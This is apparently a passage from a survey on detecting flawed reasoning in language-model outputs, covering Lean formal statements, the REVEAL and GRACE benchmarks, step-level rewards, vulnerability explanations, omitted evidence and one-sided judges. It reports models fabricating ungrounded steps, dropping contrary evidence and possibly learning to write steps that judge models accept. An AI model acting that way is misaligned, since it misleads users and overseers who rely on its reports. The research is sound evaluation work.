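In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the condition were "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, so Lean would accept a very short proof, and someone who saw only the theorem's name might think that Fermat's theorem had been proved.

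The formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that "checked in Lean" applied to the main result.

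The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists other ways to mislead a reader. An author can skip part of a proof with a placeholder, add a false axiom or redefine a standard symbol. A false axiom has the same effect as an invented premise in VeriCoT, but it is much easier to find because a single command lists every axiom a proof uses. The same command also reveals placeholders. Someone has to inspect the statement and its definitions to find redefined symbols.

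Checking the definitions behind a formal statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The post considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

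Arguments outside mathematics usually lack both agreed definitions and premises that guarantee the conclusion. To put the migraine argument into Lean, someone would have to define what it means for the drug to "work" and state as axioms how much a trial without blinding can show. Lean could then check every inference, but the dispute over trials A and B would be about the axioms.

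## Checking reasoning steps against supplied documents

Outside mathematics, the premises of an argument often come from documents such as trial reports, contracts or encyclopedia articles. A model reasoning from them can, at any step, misread a passage, invent a fact or claim more than the passage supports. Unlike a claim checker, a reasoning error detector must also determine whether the steps that combine or interpret the sources follow from them.

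### Source support and logic in REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, an early benchmark that has separate labels for whether a source supports a step's facts and whether its inferences follow from earlier steps. REVEAL contains 1,002 answers by three older models, including GPT-3, to questions that require general knowledge, facts about sports or rough estimates. Annotators sorted the 3,360 steps in these answers into those that introduce facts, those that draw inferences from earlier steps, and those that do both. They compared the facts with paragraphs from Wikipedia and judged the inferences in a separate task.

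For the second task, the annotators assumed that every stated fact was true. In one example, a model writes that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The inference from the two figures is correct, but the figure for Texas is wrong and needs a better source.

In 77.3% of the answers, at least one factual step lacked full support, while only 18.5% contained an incorrect inference. But the models had answered from memory, and a program searched Wikipedia for evidence only afterwards. The researchers examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For most of these, the program had found a relevant paragraph, but confirming the step took further knowledge or reasoning.

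The automatic verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested were better at checking facts than inferences. The highest macro-F1 was 88.4% for source support and 77.6% for logic. The verifier that scored highest on source support, a model trained to recognise entailment between short texts, scored only 47.3% on logic. Verifiers judged whole answers better when they checked each step and a program combined the results, which raised GPT-3's macro-F1 from 35.6% to 71.9%.

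### How GRACE was built

Pham and colleagues gave the models the documents before they answered, and told them to use only those texts and cite them. An ungrounded step in GRACE therefore can't be the result of a later search failing to find the evidence. The ten models were eight open ones with 7 to 35 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Two of the four datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two, ReClor and LogiQA, contain reasoning questions from American admissions tests and Chinese civil service exams.

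GRACE excludes exam questions that a reader can't answer from the passage alone, such as those asking which new fact would weaken an argument. This filter removed 65% of the ReClor questions and, together with a minimum passage length, 52% of the LogiQA questions. It made the labels clearer, but as a result GRACE barely tests how models handle evidence from outside the supplied text.

The models produced about 160,000 traces. To find out what kinds of error they contained, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B criticise a sample of steps without giving it a list of categories. It flagged over 30,000 steps. A program grouped similar critiques into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into types. Nearly all the errors on exam questions fell into one large cluster, because Qwen tended to write only that the conclusion did not follow. The researchers ran a second round with a prompt about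 the logical structure of each error, which separated the exam-question errors into four types.

### The eight types of error

Annotators used the first four types in the table for exam questions and the last four for Wikipedia questions. The examples come from traces in GRACE.

| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | Inverts a logical or causal relation | The text says a group must be united to influence legislation. The step says that an inability to unite is necessary. |
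| Wrong argument reading | Misidentifies what the passage argues or claims | The text describes an alliance that fought Napoleon. The step makes him a member of it. |
| Rule violation | Breaks a condition stated in the passage | The text says Berto does not go to Canada. The step sends him there. |
| Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the premises support | The text says "almost all" advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas. The step says every advance does. |
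| Groundedness violation | Makes a claim that no document supports | No text says where the director Mario Bava died. The step infers Rome from the mention of an embassy there. |
| Contradiction | Opposes an explicit statement | The text says the French won the Battle of Borodino. The step says the Russians won. |
| Confusion | Attaches information to the wrong thing or reverses a relationship | The text gives different Dutch and Finnish words for a type of college. The step uses the Dutch word for both countries. |
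| Evidence neglect | Says that information is missing when it is present, or loses track of a change | The text says when the Circus Maximus was built. The step says the texts give no date. |

Pham and colleagues repeated the process with a model from another family, Gemma-4-31B, and arrived at the same eight types. This is some evidence that the list doesn't depend on one model's vocabulary, although people again merged the clusters and may have had the original types in mind. The frequencies are less stable. For example, reversed reasoning accounted for 26% of the exam errors in Qwen's critiques but 13% in Gemma's critiques of the same steps.

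The next table applies both schemes to the migraine trace, with the three trial reports as the documents.

| Step | REVEAL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial A found two fewer migraine days. | Fully supported | Grounded |
| 2. Trial C found a benefit in its patients. | Partly supported | Overreaching claim |
| 3. A 2021 review agrees. | Unsupported | Groundedness violation |
| 4. So the drug removes two days a month. | Incorrect inference, if the annotator is strict | Contradiction of trial B, or overreaching claim |
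| 5. Ten days a month become eight. | Undefined if step 4 is an incorrect inference | Ungrounded, but no type fits well |

In REVEAL, the label for step 4 depends on how the annotator reads the instructions. Jacovi and colleagues define a correct inference as one that follows from the earlier steps, but in their questionnaire they asked whether it was "consistent with the previous steps". Step 4 is consistent with steps 1 to 3, so a lenient annotator could accept it. GRACE compares the step with all the supplied reports, including trial B.

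GRACE counts step 5 as ungrounded because a deduction must be based entirely on the documents, and this one depends on step 4. But GRACE has no error type for errors inherited from earlier steps. The trace also needs error types from both halves of the list, whereas GRACE's annotators and judges could choose from only four for each trace. A detector for medical arguments would probably need all eight types.

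### Right answers from ungrounded steps

Of the GRACE test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (47.3% on exam questions and 51.6% on Wikipedia questions). Luck may explain part of the exam figure, since a model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice exam despite a bad step. Lee and colleagues suggest this explanation for similar results on multiple-choice science questions. Luck can't explain much of the Wikipedia figure, because those questions aren't multiple-choice.

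Pham and colleagues describe two other ways to reach a right answer. In one, the model fills a gap from memory. One question was about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based, but the supplied passages didn't include the team's location. Qwen3.5-27B added that the team comes from Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The added fact is true, but the step is ungrounded because the fact isn't in the passages. This would be a problem for a lawyer who has to trace every fact to a document in the case file, though it would hardly matter in a quiz.

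In the other case, a later step corrects the error. One exam question states that it is fraud to sell an item you know is defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then describes a man who sold a bicycle while knowing very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first called this fraud, then wrote that the rule requires the seller to know about the defect, and chose the right option.

Ungrounded or false reasoning steps do some harm on average. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared traces that contained a false intermediate fact with clean traces for the same question, so differences in question difficulty did not affect the comparison. The traces with a false fact reached the right answer less often.

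A bad step can also cause problems on the next question. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave news articles to a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A judge model rated 67.4% of its answers as grounded but found only 6% of the traces free of ungrounded sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of the traces had no ungrounded sentences.

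They then selected traces that had a correct answer but contained an ungrounded sentence, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on that sentence. The model gave ungrounded answers to 59.5% of these questions. This rate is close to a worst case, since the researchers wrote five questions per trace and kept the one that caused the most errors. The result still suggests that many of the sentences reflected real misreadings of the article.

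### How well models find ungrounded steps

In the GRACE test set, people labelled 2,044 steps across 437 traces. Each detector received the documents, the question, the whole trace and the list of types. Step F1 in the table measures how well each detector told grounded steps from ungrounded ones. Type F1 is the average F1 over the four types that apply to a trace.

| Detector | Step F1 | Type F1 |
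|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GRACE | 68.6 | 64.8 |

Assuming that step F1 measures the detection of ungrounded steps, a detector that flags every step would average about 55 across the four datasets, which is higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B's average.

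Every model was worse at naming the type of error than at finding ungrounded steps. Gemma-4-31B scored within four points of Gemini 3.1 Pro at finding ungrounded steps but nearly 14 points lower at naming the type. A wrong label matters if someone uses it to repair the trace, because they should reread the passage to fix a contradiction, while an overstated claim may need only a qualifier such as "almost".

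Training on GRACE helped small models considerably, especially with identifying types of error. The training set contains 6,915 other traces, labelled by agreement among three judge models instead of by people.

The list of types also helped. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's step F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Pham and colleagues conclude that the list helps models diagnose errors. It may also just show how strict the annotators were, for example that they counted a true fact from memory as an error. Either way, a user who wants a model to check a trace should probably tell it which kinds of error to look for.

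Judging one step at a time had no consistent effect. It lowered Gemma's step F1 by ten points and raised Qwen's by one.

### Why the test set does not give everyday error rates

To make the test difficult, Pham and colleagues chose from the traces on which the three judge models disagreed most. All three judges had agreed on whether a step was grounded for 79.2% of all steps, so the test set leaves out most of the easy cases, both sound and faulty.

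Suppose the judges agree that 900 of 1,000 traces are sound and 60 are flawed, but disagree about the other 40. People then examine those 40 and find that 20 are flawed. A test set built from the disputed traces would have an error rate of 50%, but the rate among all the traces would be (60 + 20) ÷ 1,000 = 8%.

The same applies to the 49.5% figure, which describes traces with disputed errors, many of them by small models. Obvious errors may lead to wrong answers more often than subtle ones. If so, a smaller share of flawed traces would have right answers in ordinary use. GRACE shows that flawed reasoning occurs alongside right answers across many models and kinds of question, but it does not measure how often users will encounter this.

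The selection also affects the comparison of detectors. The judges were two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model, and whenever they disagreed about a step, at least one of them was wrong. The test set therefore over-represents steps that these models find difficult, and Qwen and Gemma would probably score closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro on randomly chosen traces.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

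If wrong steps often lead to right answers, training a model only on its answers can reward bad reasoning. Pham and colleagues tested this with a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In one version, the reward was the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. In the other, the researchers added the share of steps that a small scorer trained on GRACE judged to be grounded. For example, a right answer with one grounded step out of four earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and one with four grounded steps earns 2. With the answer reward alone, both earn 1. (Both versions also had a penalty for output in the wrong format.)

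The table shows the results for Qwen3 models of three sizes. Qwen3.5-27B judged the share of grounded steps.

| Model | Reward | Exam score | Wikipedia score | Grounded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% |
| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% |
| 4B | Before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% |
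| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% |
| 8B | Before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% |

The answer reward alone raised the smallest model's scores but lowered its share of grounded steps by four points. Adding the step reward raised both. The 8B model showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The 4B model's share of grounded steps did not fall with the answer reward alone, so that reward does not always reduce grounding.

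The gains in grounding may be somewhat inflated. The step scorer was trained on labels on which Qwen3.5-27B and the other judges had largely agreed, and Qwen3.5-27B then judged the results. The gains were similar when Gemma-4-31B was the judge, but one of the judges used for the labels was also a Gemma model. The trained models may therefore have learned partly to write steps that these judges accept. A model could also raise its share of grounded steps by adding trivial ones that restate the passage. Human labels on the trained models' traces would help show whether either happened. The higher answer scores don't depend on the judges, so they are better evidence that the step reward helped.

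During training, Nie and colleagues cut a reasoning trace off at its first ungrounded sentence, had the model continue from there, and compared the new continuation with the bad one. Combined with a reward for each grounded sentence, this raised their 1.5B model's average answer score from 44.9 to 62.3 and its share of grounded answers from 66% to 80%. They also report that rewarding only the outcome increased hallucinations in the trace.

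*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the credit for each reasoning step during training. When a trace succeeded, steps that used the required evidence got full credit and other steps got less. When a trace failed, steps that used the required evidence got a smaller penalty. The method reduced hallucinated answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points compared with earlier training methods, and increased correct answers by 1.6. But it checks only which evidence a step uses, so a step that draws a bad conclusion from the right passage could still earn full credit.

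These results don't show that improving a model's reasoning generally makes it less factually reliable. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that a particular change had both effects. The 1.7B model's drop was in agreement with supplied texts, and the step reward reversed it.

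### Explanations of software vulnerabilities

The supplied document can also be program code. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) studied models that look for security vulnerabilities and explain what they find. One common vulnerability is a "use-after-free", in which a program releases memory and then uses it again.

In one example, a function removes an entry from a cache. An outdated comment suggests that `cache_remove` releases the entry's memory, but it only removes the entry from an index. The function releases the memory several lines later and then reads the entry's name. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, but its explanation relied on the comment and misidentified a harmless line between `cache_remove` and the actual release as the error. A programmer who followed this explanation would change the wrong line and leave the vulnerability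 in place.

Hu and colleagues had two security experts review four models' explanations of 64 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable only 46% to 60% of the time. Between 19% and 34% of their explanations relied on claims that couldn't be confirmed from the supplied code, such as claims about how a function defined elsewhere behaves. The detailed results don't support the abstract's statement that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The closest figure in those results is 61%, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's claims about outside facts that were wrong.

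The researchers then built VERA, an auditing program that has the model fill in a form instead of writing free prose. The form lists the relevant variables and operations, each change in the state of the memory, the model's assessment of each type of vulnerability, and the verdict. VERA checks the form for eight kinds of error, including missing operations, invented execution paths, unsupported assumptions and verdicts that conflict with the rest of the form. Ordinary code does most of the checking, and a language model handles questions of meaning. In the cache example, VERA can detect that the form omits the real release and that nothing in the supplied code shows `cache_remove` releasing memory.

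In tests with six models, errors were about as common in forms with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, VERA found faulty state changes in 39% of both groups, and conflicts involving the verdict in 64% of the correct group and 59% of the incorrect one. Errors were more closely linked to wrong answers in *Thinking to Recall*, where false facts lowered the chance of a right answer. One possible reason for the difference is that the verdicts were often little better than guesses, as they were in the experts' review, in which case a correct verdict would be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

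Hu and colleagues also had language models judge ordinary prose explanations of the same functions. These judges passed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA had found an error in the form. The form and the explanation are separate outputs, and a model may forget to list an operation in a long form without making that mistake in its explanation. The 86.8% is therefore not the share of prose errors that the judges missed.

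In a test with deliberately inserted errors, VERA's ordinary code caught every error in state changes and final verdicts, but only 53% to 71% of the errors that involved incomplete or incorrect lists of variables, operations and steps. Detecting unsupported assumptions, the closest match to GRACE's groundedness violations, required a language model. GPT-4.1 caught 20% to 47% of them, depending on the type of vulnerability, while Mistral Large caught 90% to 100%.

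## Finding evidence that was left out

An answer that describes trials A and C accurately but never mentions trial B contains no false sentence. A detector can find the omission only if it can determine what the answer should have contained.

Models are poor at finding omissions even when they have the full text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a document when they also had the original. They did badly, especially when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, perhaps because a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, can't act on text that isn't there.

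*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. The researchers paired sound notes with copies that each contained one error, and measured how often a judge model rated the flawed copy lower. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

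Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped, since this replaces a vague question about gaps with many specific ones. One version of this procedure flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the sound ones. It also relied on a transcript that contained everything the note could include, and no such transcript exists for a research question.

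### Evidence recall

If someone has already listed the documents that a question requires, a program can calculate the evidence recall:

evidence recall = needed documents that the model read ÷ all needed documents

In the migraine example the list is trials A, B and C. A model that read only A and C has a recall of 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. This figure understates the problem, because trial B had 900 of the 1,060 patients. Weighted by patients, recall is 160 ÷ 1,060 = 0.15.

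The same formula also works for the documents that the answer mentions. If the model opened trial B but left it out of the answer, its recall is 1 for reading and 0.67 for reporting, so the error is in how it used the evidence, not in its search.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, used such lists to count the failed answers that had missing evidence. Their questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. A model is given the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and can read up to six, while keeping notes on what it has concluded and what it still needs. The same model then writes the answer in a separate call that includes only the question and the paragraphs it chose, so mistakes in the notes can affect the answer only through the choice of paragraphs.

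Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini produced 6,000 answers, of which 2,758 did not exactly match the reference answer. In 1,248 of these cases (45%) the model had missed at least one needed paragraph, and in the other 1,510 it had read them all. The share with missing evidence ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of the 2,758 answers were correct but worded differently from the reference, so the number of real failures is lower.

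Even when a paragraph is missing, the answer may have failed for another reason. To test whether the omission was the cause, Diehl and Lim repeated the final call for the 1,248 cases, this time with different evidence.

| Evidence in the repeated call | Exact matches out of 1,248 |
|---|---|
| The same paragraphs | 17 (1.4%) |
| Up to two more paragraphs, chosen by the model | 174 (13.9%) |
| All the missing paragraphs | 335 (26.8%) |

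The missing paragraphs clearly mattered, because asking again without supplying them changed almost nothing. But nearly three quarters of the answers still didn't match when the evidence was complete. Low recall therefore shows that evidence is missing, but not that the missing evidence caused the error.

Higher recall did not always produce better answers. On one set of questions, a version of the method that read twice as many paragraphs raised Haiku's recall from 84% to 91%, with no reliable change in the quality of its answers.

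### A fresh search for contrary evidence

Most questions come without a list of the documents needed to answer them, but a detector can run a new search and compare the results with the answer. Searching for "evidence that the drug prevents migraine" would probably return trial A again. A neutral query such as "double-blind trials of the drug for migraine", or a search for null results, is more likely to find trial B.

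Diehl and Lim tested a limited form of this. For each of the 6,000 questions, they gave a model the question, the paragraphs already read and the titles of the unread ones, and used a separate call to determine whether to read up to two more. The model requested more paragraphs for 2,915 questions, and about half of those were missing a needed paragraph. Average recall rose from 84% to 91%. The extra reading turned 211 failed answers into exact matches, but 83 answers that had matched before no longer did. It also required 37% more model calls.

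These searches covered at most 20 paragraphs, all of which were available. A search of the medical literature can miss trial B because the database doesn't index it or because nobody published it. Trials that find no effect are less likely to be published.

Research assistants could also record disagreements between sources as they find them. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) propose "contradiction transparency" as one of four measures for auditing such systems. A record of disagreements would help a reader if the assistant had found trial B and dropped it from the report, but not if the assistant had never found the trial.

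### Adding, removing and reordering documents

Another test is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. If someone adds trial B to the model's documents and the conclusion changes from "two fewer days" to "no clear benefit", the original answer depended on the omission. If the conclusion stays the same, the model may be discounting trial B for a good reason or simply ignoring it. Removing trial A leaves the figure of two days without a source, which shows that it came entirely from 60 patients who knew what they were taking.

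Answers vary from run to run, so the tester should also repeat the question with the original documents as a control. Diehl and Lim's 17 matches from unchanged paragraphs serve this purpose.

Reordering documents tests whether an agent's search is biased. An agent that reads a favourable document early may search for similar ones and stop before it finds anything unfavourable. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same pool of documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones ranked first. Each document had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction and strength of its evidence.

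With a public research agent and 36 contested claims, the average score of the first two documents read shifted by 0.58 when the order changed. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the paired runs. The shift was 0.24 when two smaller models did the searching on 200 questions from medical reviews. These figures cover only what the agents read, so they show a risk of one-sided reports but not how often such reports occur.

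How large the omission looks in the migraine trials depends on the scoring. In the medical test, a trial that found no significant difference scores close to 0. If a reduction in migraine days counts as positive, trial A might score 1, trial B 0 and trial C 0.5. The average is 0.5 for the whole pool and 0.75 for A and C alone, so the omission looks modest. Weighting by patients lowers the pool average to 0.10. Xiao and colleagues weight all documents equally but note that an auditor could choose other weights in advance.

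They also developed a method, CESS, for estimating the pool average from the documents that an agent happened to read. It starts with a predicted score for every document and corrects the prediction using the documents read, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to pick. For a search that reads one document, the basic formula is:

estimate = average predicted score + (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (number of documents × probability of picking this one)

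Suppose the predicted score is 0.5 for all three migraine trials, and the agent picks A with probability 0.6, C with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1.

| Trial picked | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (3 × 0.6) | 0.78 |
| C | 0.5 + 0 ÷ (3 × 0.3) | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ (3 × 0.1) | −1.17 |

Over many searches the estimates average 0.5, which is correct, while the raw scores of the trials picked would average 0.75. But a single estimate can be far off, such as −1.17, which is outside the scale. CESS therefore pulls each estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction.

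With the public agent, CESS had an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the raw average of the documents read. But averaging the predictions without using anything the agent had read gave an error of 0.24, so almost all of the improvement came from the predictions. On the medical questions, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.16.

CESS also requires a known pool of documents and a log of the agent's probabilities, which users of commercial assistants don't have. If the agent had no chance of picking trial B, the method could give only a range, here from 0.17 to 0.83.

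### Counting statements on each side

An auditor who has only the finished answer can compare how much of it supports each side. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, label each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral towards the position implied by the question:

one-sided answer = 0 if the answer contains statements both for and against, and 1 otherwise

An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and a judge model also gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings.

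They put 168 debate questions to public systems in August 2025. In deep research mode, 55% of GPT-5's answers were one-sided, compared with 63% for both Perplexity and You.com, 80% for Gemini and 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. Fewer than 20% of any system's answers were overconfident, so most of the one-sided answers used cautious language. All of these systems have since changed, and the rates may be different now.

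The wording of the questions probably raised the rates. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which asks for reasons on only one side. Venkit and colleagues also show GPT-5 giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. An auditor can test for omissions by asking why the migraine drug works and then why it doesn't. If trial B appears only in the second answer, the model could find the trial but left it out of the first.

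The measure is crude, because an answer needs only one opposing statement to pass. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements and Gemini's 24, so GPT-5 had many more chances to include one. An answer about the migraine drug that cited trials A and C and added "some patients may not benefit" would pass without mentioning trial B. An answer that smoking causes cancer could fail for correctly including no opposing statements. Requiring equal space for both sides would not be a better rule, because trial B deserves far more weight than trial A.

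*DRBench Pro* (2026) measures coverage instead of balance. It arranges the expected content of a report in a tree and scores breadth across lines of research separately from depth within each line. If the tree for the migraine question had a branch for blinded trials, an answer that left out trial B would lose points there, however balanced its statements were.

### Judges that choose a side

Finding trial B is not enough if the judge model receives all three trials but reports only one side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The title refers to cases where the correct label is "conflicting" but the judge returns "supported" or "refuted".

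One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu tested four newer judges on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset, each with conflicting evidence. In the main prompt, Xu described in detail when to use the label "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. A neutral prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each.

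| Judge | One-sided verdicts, detailed prompt | One-sided verdicts, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |

Clear instructions help a lot, but they also made false reports of conflict more common. With the detailed prompt, the judges labelled 4% to 18% of claims with one-sided evidence as conflicting, compared with 0% to 3% with the neutral prompt.

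Two of the four judges often recognised the conflict when Xu asked about it separately. In a new conversation, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both in 29 of the 44 cases in which it had returned a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges answered this question too unreliably to support a conclusion.

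One possible fix is to have a judge list the evidence for and against before it decides. This reduced one-sided verdicts by 8 to 11 percentage points for three of the judges but did not help Mistral. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it removed 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false reports of conflict.

"Conflicting" is not always the best verdict, either. Trials A and B disagree on whether the migraine drug works for patients in general, but a careful reader would give much more weight to the larger, blinded trial. A useful judge should report both results and explain why one counts for more.

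### Why models stop looking

Models may overlook contrary evidence because they already favour an answer. Wan, Jia and Li tested this on three small models with multiple-choice questions in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They measured each model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave to the options before writing any reasoning, then had it reason and answer.

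When the model strongly favored one option at the start, it tended to write less, give fewer reasons against the alternatives and keep its original choice. The detailed results are correlations, and they are for Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. Easy questions may need less argument, but it is harder to explain in this way why the model also tended to keep its first choice when it was confidently wrong.

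A text can also make some evidence easier to overlook. In *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026), models read mystery stories and were asked to select the sentences that mattered most for solving the case. In one story, a sentence that cast suspicion on a character stood next to one that pointed to the character's innocence. In 37 runs, models chose the incriminating sentence 25 times and never chose the exonerating one. This was a pilot with two stories, and the story writers had deliberately made the important clues inconspicuous.

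The most detailed study of incomplete searching concerns medicine. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer. In each of three rounds, a model could request one item of information at a time, such as a blood test or a biopsy, before it committed to a diagnosis and treatment. The researchers used these definitions for errors in the traces:

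| Error | Definition | Possible form in the migraine example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Holding on to a first impression despite contrary information | Reading trial B but keeping the estimate from trial A |
| Confirmation bias | Attending selectively to supporting evidence | Noting only favourable trials |
| Premature closure | Accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately | Recommending the drug without looking for a blinded trial |
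| Search satisficing | Ending the search after one plausible explanation | Stopping after trial A |

Braitsch and colleagues measured "information utilization", the share of the available items that a model obtained. It was about 57% in the first two rounds and 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models with higher utilization were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69), though this may be because stronger models are better at both searching and diagnosing. Unlike evidence recall, utilization counts every available item, including tests that a good doctor might not order.

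The traces showed little sign of the missing information. A judge model rated 91% of them as high-quality clinical reasoning and found errors in only 9%, but the 32 models' average accuracy was 56%. The labelling scheme did not count incomplete workups or missed findings as errors, and the judge considered only the information the model had at the time. A model could therefore skip a decisive genetic test and still get a high score for reasoning carefully about the information it had.

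Models often stuck with their first impressions. When the first diagnosis was not fully correct, the last one was also not fully correct in 66% of cases. Anchoring does not explain all of these cases, because the last round required a more precise diagnosis, and many models named the right disease but never determined its subtype.

### When leaving evidence out is legitimate

Every useful answer omits some information. An answer about the migraine drug can reasonably omit a second report of the same patients, a retracted trial or a study of a different drug. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise medical note can leave out facts from the consultation, but they count each removed fact as an omission in their benchmark.

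A practical test is whether the missing evidence would change the conclusion or how confident a reader should be in it. Trial B clearly meets this test because including it removes nearly all of the estimated benefit. Trial C hardly changes the estimate for patients in general, but it may be the most important trial for a reader who has migraine with aura.

People often disagree with each other about such judgements, and so do models. When two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria, Fox and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.18. With written criteria, two other models reached 0.66 on a larger set. Xu asked two people which of 20 claims had conflicting evidence that a verdict should preserve. One chose three claims and the other chose two, with none in common. The rates for one-sided verdicts therefore depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu has not been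 able to confirm independently.

The list of needed evidence has the same weakness. According to *DRBench Pro*, benchmarks for research assistants take their expected content from expert reports, Wikipedia, generated criteria or graphs of related research. If the expert who wrote the reference report overlooked trial B, an answer that omitted it could get full marks for coverage, and an answer that included it would get no credit for it. A model that writes the criteria may overlook the same evidence as the model being tested.

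Systematic reviewers reduce this problem by deciding which kinds of study to include before they look at the results. A user can ask a research assistant to do the same and to list the studies it excluded, with a reason for each. The rule "Include every randomised, double-blind trial with at least 100 patients" would include trial B regardless of its result, and readers could see the rule and dispute it.

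## Finding evidence that was gathered but not used

A research assistant can follow an inclusion rule, open the report of trial B and still conclude that the drug removes two migraine days a month. A check for unread evidence would find nothing wrong, because the assistant read all three reports. A detector has to establish what the assistant did with trial B's result after reading it.

Researchers have tried two main ways of finding unused evidence. One is to label each step of a trace by its role in the inquiry and look for results that no later step uses. The other is to give an agent a problem in an artificial world that the researchers fully understand, so that they can calculate what each result implied.

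### Turning a trace into a graph

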